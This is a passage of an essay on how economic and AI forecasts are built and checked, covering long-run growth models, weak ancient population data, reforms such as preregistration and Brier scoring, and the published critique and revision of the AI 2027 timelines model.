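Better methods can remove some errors. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, a November 2026 working paper by Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, covers 1,659 regions and finds that allowing for different warming in different seasons raises estimated damage by about 16 percent. That change is small compared with the range of published estimates, which according to ProMarket runs from near zero to about 60 percent of world GDP. ProMarket also describes a study concluding that historical data cannot determine the size of the damage, however much economists collect. One reason this may be right is that a single hot year can have different effects from a century of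 heat. Farmers can't change crops during a heatwave but can over decades, which would make the long-run damage smaller. Repeated heat, however, could ruin land or cities that would recover from one bad year.

### Ten thousand years on one curve

Long-run growth models start from the argument that larger populations make faster technical progress. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) assumes that every person has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. For most of history, better technology fed more people instead of making each of them richer. Population's percentage growth rate should therefore be proportional to its size.

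Kremer's data roughly fit this. About 4 million people lived in 10,000 BC, and the population was growing by 0.0045 percent a year. By 1800 there were 900 million people, growing by 0.6 percent a year, and by 1960 there were 3 billion, growing by 2 percent.

The rule predicts an infinite population within decades. In 1960, the scientist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had already fitted a similar curve and announced, apparently as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. Population growth peaked in 1968 and has since more than halved, because richer people have fewer children. The simple rule failed within a few years of fitting almost perfectly, though Kremer's fuller model allows for people having fewer children as they get richer.

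Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, replaced population with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He estimated that when the economy doubles, its growth rate tends to rise by a bit under half. He also added random shocks, so that events such as plagues and wars could change the economy's path for centuries. In the fitted model, output most likely becomes infinite around 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that it never does is 1 in 10^69.

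That last number shows how little a model's own measure of uncertainty may cover. Roodman explains in a footnote that the simulations assume the equation is right. If there is a 10 percent chance that the equation is wrong in a way that rules out an explosion, the chance of no explosion is at least 10 percent.

Roodman tested the equation by fitting it to the data before each date and checking how well it predicted the next figure. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. So the model underpredicted growth during the Industrial Revolution and has overpredicted it in recent decades, the period closest to the one people want to forecast. Roodman takes the model's infinite output as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, not as a forecast. When he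 added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy exploded and then collapsed.

### From ancient growth to AI

Roodman writes that if the long-run pattern continues, AI is the most plausible route to another explosion. Davidson (2021) makes the argument more fully in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* More ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop broke when people began to have fewer children as they got richer, which would explain why income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for 150 years. AI that does the work of people would restart the loop, as in the explosive-growth models built from tasks and research. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson also calculates that Roodman's model implies a 50 percent chance of world growth reaching 30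 percent a year by 2043.

Using the long record to show that the loop operated requires knowing how many people lived in ancient times. Kremer's main source is the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who wrote of their methods that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often."

Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, shows how they filled the gaps. They gave 35 percent of countries the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. They assumed that Afghanistan always had half as many people as Iran until 1900. They defended their world total for the year 1 partly because it fitted the "exponentially rising curve" that they believed population had followed. Anyone who then fits a curve to their figures is partly measuring what McEvedy and Jones believed. (A truly exponential curve has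 a constant growth rate, so this assumption might have hidden an acceleration as easily as created one.)

Output figures have the same problem, because before 1800 they are mostly population figures multiplied by a subsistence income. Roodman's first data point is 4 million people times $400.

Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel agrees that growth accelerated around the Industrial Revolution, but argues that a single jump explains the evidence at least as well as a steady acceleration since the invention of farming. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, noted that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of the year 1 could undo the apparent acceleration before 1500. Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC and 1500 show how:

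| Population in the year 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Yearly growth, year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer's figure) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million (1.5 times as many) | 0.042% | 0.034% |

### How the defenders reply

Kremer anticipated the complaint about data. He argued that errors in early growth rates may be proportionally large but must be tiny in absolute terms, since a population that grew fast for thousands of years could hardly have stayed so small. This argument supports the broad claim that growth is much faster now than in prehistory. He also found the same pattern in three other sets of estimates, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because McEvedy and Jones had compared their world totals with earlier ones and, as Guinnane points out, the agreement is largely by construction.

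Kremer's best evidence, which doesn't need a population history, comes from five regions that rising seas separated when the ice sheets melted: the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have had better technology when Europeans arrived, and they did. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. The chance of getting five regions in this order at random is 1 in 120. Larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, though, so population may not have been the only cause.

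Christiano accepts that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too poor to use, but argues that discarding them changes little. Growth has clearly accelerated since 1500, when the data are better, and a model with one smooth acceleration needs fewer assumptions than one with separate jumps. This is reasonable, but the acceleration since 1500 came mostly from the Industrial Revolution, and we can't tell from one event whether such events are part of a continuing trend.

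Roodman replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post that Garfinkel mostly tested whether growth rises exactly in proportion to the size of the economy, when any tendency for growth to rise with size is enough to produce an explosion eventually. He concedes that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may be no more informative than verbal argument, and that growth may well have accelerated in separate bursts. But bursts don't rule out an explosion. Robin Hanson modelled history as a series of bursts in 2000 and predicted that after the next one the economy could double every few days or weeks, although he had only a few earlier bursts to extrapolate from.

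The record therefore gives modest support to the claim that AI could speed up growth. It shows that steady growth has lasted only 150 years, a short part of history, and need not continue. Whether AI would restart the loop depends on how much of research and production it can take over, and ancient population data contain no evidence about that.

### Where the fitted curves part

In both literatures, we can learn very little about large changes from small ones, as with the elasticity of substitution in models of AI. Nordhaus's and Weitzman's functions agree on the present climate, and a single jump and a continuing acceleration both fit the growth record fairly well. More data of the same kind would make the estimates more precise within the observed range but would barely narrow the gap between the competing models outside it.

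Evidence about mechanisms can help more. Crop scientists can grow wheat at temperatures that no wheat-growing region has yet reached, and physiologists know roughly how much heat and humidity a person can survive. Such evidence can make some damage functions hard to believe, though it doesn't give the loss of GDP at 6 degrees of warming. The equivalent for AI would be to measure how research changes as machines do more of it. Predicting the effects of full automation from partial automation would still require extrapolation, but much less than predicting 2047 from data that start with ancient farming.

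## Which research reforms should AI forecasters adopt?

When the data can't show which curve is right, readers have to judge a forecast partly by how it was made. Social scientists have developed several reforms that make that judgment easier, mostly for journal articles reporting experiments and regressions. Many AI forecasts are blog posts or working papers that no journal editor has checked, so some of the reforms need adapting.

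### Sharing data and code

Many economics and political science journals now require authors to share their data and code. Some employ a data editor, who enforces the rule and reruns the analysis before publication. Sharing rose sharply between 2014 and 2023 in the journals that Brodeur and colleagues examined for *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*. In journals that appointed a data editor during those years, much of the improvement came within a year of the appointment, which suggests that enforcement helped.

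Miske and colleagues compared journals with and without data-sharing rules. They could get the data for 66 to 100 percent of papers in journals with a rule, depending on the rule, and for 16 percent in journals without one. Among the papers they tested, they exactly reproduced 65 to 72 percent of those published under a rule and 40 percent of the rest. They call this evidence "only suggestive". Journals in economics and political science are also much more likely to have rules, so part of the gap may come from how those fields train researchers.

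Sharing data and code is the first reform AI forecasters should copy. It takes little effort, since a forecasting model may be only a few hundred lines of code. Confidential data, such as payroll records or an AI company's usage logs, are harder to share. Miske and colleagues suggest that researchers who use such data explain how they got permission, so that others can follow the same steps, or publish an artificial dataset with the same statistical patterns. Having to explain how permission was obtained might have exposed the MIT study of materials scientists much sooner.

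### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Researchers who preregister a study file their hypotheses, and ideally a full analysis plan, before they see the data. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large, publicly funded American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. They found a significant benefit in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since better standard care could also have made new treatments look less effective. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues found that registering an experiment did little by itself to reduce the suspicious cluster of results just above the significance threshold, while a detailed analysis plan did reduce it.

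The best-known claim for these reforms as a package came from a paper that *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2023 and retracted in September 2024. John Protzko and colleagues reported that four laboratories had used preregistration, large samples and open materials to test 16 new findings, and that 86 percent of the replications succeeded. The paper stated that its analyses were preregistered, but the ones behind its main claim were not, and the researchers had chosen some measures after seeing the data. The study also had no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way, so it could not have shown that the reforms caused the high success rate even if it had been otherwise sound. The retraction leaves less evidence for the reforms, but it is not evidence that they don't work.

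Preregistration works as well for trials of AI tools and studies of AI's effect on employment as it does for other experiments and regressions. Forecasters have to adapt it, because a forecast for 2035 rarely includes a significance test.

### Assumptions instead of significance tests

Forecasters practice their own version of flexible analysis when they adjust an elasticity or a growth rate until the result looks right. This may not be deliberate, since people tend to look for mistakes only when an answer surprises them.

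Forecasters can guard against bias by writing down their inputs before they run the model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that its forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, and discloses that one of them had first seen the output of a simpler version. A short disclosure like this takes little effort and helps readers judge how much weight to give to agreement between the model and the forecasters' earlier opinions.

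Inputs chosen in advance can still be wrong, so forecasters should also vary every uncertain input at once and report the spread of results. For example, Acemoglu's formula for AI's ten-year effect on productivity gives 6.8 percent with Aghion and Bunel's preferred inputs. They also published the range they thought defensible for each input. The table shows the formula's results when the inputs vary within those ranges, with every value in a range equally likely.

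| What varies | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Only the share of the economy exposed to AI | 2.1% to 7.8% |
| Only the share of that where AI is worth using | 3.1% to 10.9% |
| Only the saving in labour costs | 4.6% to 6.8% |
| All three, independently | median 3.9%; 80% of runs between 1.9% and 7.3% |
| All three, rising and falling together | median 4.2%; 80% of runs between 1.1% and 10.3% |

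When all the inputs vary independently, only about one run in eight exceeds 6.8 percent, although the first three rows make that figure look like a reasonable central estimate. This is because two of the three preferred inputs are well above the middle of their ranges and the third is close to the middle. The last row matters because the inputs may be linked. Cheaper and better AI would probably be worth using on more tasks and also save more on each, which widens the spread.

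METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts when AI will do nearly all AI research and development by varying all of a model's parameters at once. Thomas Kwa started from a model with 33 parameters, one of which could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He cut the number to eight and drew random values for all of them in each run. The median run reaches 99 percent automation in 2032. He found that a date after 2036 would require both that software become much harder to improve and that each improvement automate little extra work. Someone who varied one parameter at a time could miss that combination. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the project and describes his inputs as "basically educated guesses", so the method shows what follows from his uncertainty but can't make the guesses more accurate.

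Random draws also leave the equations unchanged, so testing those requires several teams to answer the same question separately. In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues reported the results of 73 teams that used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. About a quarter of the teams' estimates were significantly negative, 17 percent were significantly positive, and the rest were indistinguishable from zero. Anyone who read only one team's report would not have known that the results varied this much. Such projects don't reveal which team is right, and they are expensive.

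For AI forecasts, the teams should each build their own model from scratch. Three people who put their own numbers into a shared model will miss any mistake in its equations. One person using three methods is not much better. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, became somewhat more confident when he was struck that three ways of extrapolating to automated coding gave him nearly the same date "independently", even though he had chosen the inputs for all three.

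### Collecting and scoring predictions

Researchers increasingly ask people to predict a study's result before anyone knows it, which prevents readers from deciding afterwards that the result was obvious. When METR found that AI had slowed experienced programmers down, nobody could plausibly say that economists had expected it, because their forecasts of a large speed-up were already recorded. Advance predictions also make a null result more informative if they show that most experts expected a large effect.

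The Brier score is the usual way to score a probability. The scorer subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from the probability and squares the difference. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so a forecast of 90 percent for something that doesn't happen scores 0.81.

Conditional forecasts add a difficulty. Suppose two forecasters give these probabilities that unemployment will be above 6 percent in 2030:

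| If AI progress is | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5% | 5% |
| Moderate | 10% | 20% |
| Rapid | 30% | 80% |

If progress turns out to be moderate and unemployment stays at 5 percent, A scores 0.01 and B scores 0.04. In that case nobody can score the bottom row, because rapid progress didn't happen. But A and B disagree most in that row, and A's slightly better score is little evidence about who was right there. If progress were rapid and unemployment reached 8 percent, A would score 0.49 and B would score 0.04.

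Forecasters can reduce the problem by also giving a probability for each condition, which can be scored whether or not the condition is met, and by including conditions that will be settled within a year or two. They can also test models by rerunning them later with real inputs. None of the sets of inputs that Korinek and colleagues chose for 2030 is likely to come true exactly, but if they archive the code now, somebody can enter the adoption and productivity figures observed in 2030 and compare the model's wages and unemployment with the real ones. The Bank of England did a similar check of its inflation models using actual energy prices, but chose its method after the event.

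A conditional forecast also doesn't estimate the effect of its condition. People might expect high unemployment in a year when governments restrict AI because high unemployment would lead governments to restrict it.

In *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, Lee (2026) proposes making such scoring routine. Machine-learning researchers normally test a model on data they withheld from its training, and they have made fast progress by competing on shared tests. Lee suggests contests in which teams use common data to forecast wages, AI adoption or employment by occupation, with Brier scores calculated as the outcomes arrive. Labour-market specialists would choose the questions so that teams couldn't succeed with easy predictions of no practical use.

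Lee proposes these contests but reports no results. They would have to use future data, because a test on withheld data from 2015 to 2022 would reward models for predicting an economy with almost no generative AI. Agencies also publish official statistics late and then revise them, so the rules would have to specify which release counts. Even with these limits, a few years of scores on one-year forecasts would be a large improvement on having none. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

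### What happened to the AI 2027 model

The most thorough public check of an AI forecast so far concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It describes AI becoming superhuman during 2027, which they considered the most likely year, though their median dates were later. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The scenario drew on a statistical model of when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that could do everything the company's best engineers do, much faster and more cheaply.

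The simpler version of the model extends AI's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that AI can complete with a given success rate, in this case 80 percent. The starting point was 15 minutes, and the horizon doubled in 4.5 months. In about 40 percent of runs, each further doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for endlessly many doublings is then

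4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years. The pseudonymous physicist titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, pointed out that this happens wherever the curve starts. An AI that could only manage tasks lasting a nanosecond would become a superhuman coder by the same deadline.

The 10 percent therefore matters enormously, but the modellers had given it no uncertainty. If the curve starts in April 2025, the deadline depends on that number as follows:

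| How much faster each doubling is | Time until the horizon is infinite | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 months | October 2032 |
| 10% | 45 months | January 2029 |
| 15% | 30 months | October 2027 |
| 20% | 22.5 months | early 2027 |

These dates leave out a further speed-up that the model added for AI's help with research. That part was also faulty, because when applied to past years it implied that AI progress was 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, while one of the modellers estimated the gain from AI tools at 3 to 30 percent.

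By reading the code, titotal also found that it didn't match the published description. The modellers had fitted a curve to scores on a test of AI research skills, but the simulation never used it. They widely shared a graph as the forecast, but it did not come from the model, and its caption gave the 15 percent figure instead of 10. Two three-parameter curves fitted the 11 data points about equally well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

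The modellers had offered a bounty for criticism and paid $500 each to titotal and Peter Johnson. In their full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025), they accepted several mistakes and said that fixing the bug in the research speed-up pushed back the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections together moved that date from August 2027 to November 2029 in the simpler version, and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 percent.

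They kept the accelerating curve and now think they should have given it more weight. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by their definition, an infinite time horizon, so if such an AI is possible, the curve must eventually rise faster than an exponential. This is a fair argument for some acceleration at some point, but it doesn't support a steady 10 percent from 2025 onwards. They also argue that people have to plan for AI anyway, and that a flawed model plus judgement is better than judgement alone. This holds only if readers know how flawed the model is, which most of them had no way of knowing in April 2025.

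Bounties totaling $1,000 helped to move a famous forecast by 27 months, but we shouldn't expect other checks to cost so little. The critique was as long as a short book chapter, and titotal wrote it in spare time because the scenario kept spreading. The teams in Brodeur and colleagues' project spent an average of 13 working days on each check, so a $500 bounty would pay less than $40 a day. Forecasts that attract less attention will need funders who pay checkers properly. Sarma and colleagues want such checks to come from several kinds of institution, all independent of the companies whose future is being forecast.

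Lifland and Kokotajlo could also grade their own forecast, *AI 2027*, because it contained many dated predictions. In February 2026, they estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The best score on a leading programming test was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, compared with the 85 percent they had predicted. Progress on the time horizon was at 104 percent of the predicted pace if the prediction was a typical run of the model, but only 66 percent if it was the mistaken graph. A forecaster who wants a fair score should therefore archive the exact curve on the day of publication.

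Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have kept revising their dates. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That August, the group said its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption makes the forecasts harder to score, because almost any law, shortage of money or cautious decision could count as a slowdown. The group could mostly solve this problem by stating in advance how large a slowdown would void a forecast.

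One AI forecast was tested in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4 percent. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development.

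One method used by Lifland and colleagues keeps only the runs of the old model that match the new estimate. This is the right way to update if the old model was sound and something unlikely happened, but if the equations are wrong, the surviving runs may have reached the right number for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues examine several explanations for the model's failure and say they could not reach strong conclusions. They also compare the method's result with simpler extrapolations, which mostly give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

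The critique showed that the model supported an early date much less than its readers believed. It was never evidence that progress would be slow, so progress in 2026 doesn't undo it. An early date can still be right for other reasons, and the measured acceleration is better evidence for one than the original curve was.

### Can AI agents do the checking?

Checking papers would be much cheaper if AI could do it. In an experiment that the Institute for Replication reported in 2025, 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce the results of social science papers. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some left nearly all the work to it. The last group's success rate was 57 percentage points lower than that of the teams without AI. Teams that used AI as an assistant reproduced results about as often as those without it but found fewer major errors, perhaps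 because they read the code less closely.

Those results come from chatbots that are now long out of date. In CORE-Bench, a test that uses papers from computer science, medicine and social science, an agent must get each paper's original code running and report the results. The best agent succeeded on 21 percent of the hardest tasks in 2024. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of the test's creators, declared it solved when Claude Opus 4.5's score reached 95 percent after he corrected grading errors. In January 2026 the political scientist Andrew Hall had an agent reproduce one of his own papers, on voting by mail, and extend it with newer elections. A researcher who checked the work by hand found it largely accurate, with a few mistakes. This was only one paper, and the model may have seen it in training.

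Running existing code is the easiest part of checking a forecast. An agent that reran the AI 2027 simulation perfectly would have confirmed the published dates. The useful discoveries came from comparing the code with its description and asking whether the curve made sense. Current agents can probably do much of this, and forecasters could have one look for such mismatches before they publish. But if similar models write an analysis and then check it, they may miss the same errors. Language models did the primary drafting of Sarma and colleagues' review, for example, though people checked the facts and revised the text.

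Using a paper's wording to predict whether its findings will replicate is a much less promising shortcut. *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* criticises a 2023 attempt that trained a model on 388 papers and then rated more than 14,000 others, many from quite different journals and fields. The model relied on features of the text, which authors could easily change once funders or editors began to use the ratings. Similarly, if a checker judged the write-up of a forecast, the forecaster could make it sound more careful without changing the forecasting model. It is harder to fool a checker that runs the code with different assumptions and reports how much the answer changes.
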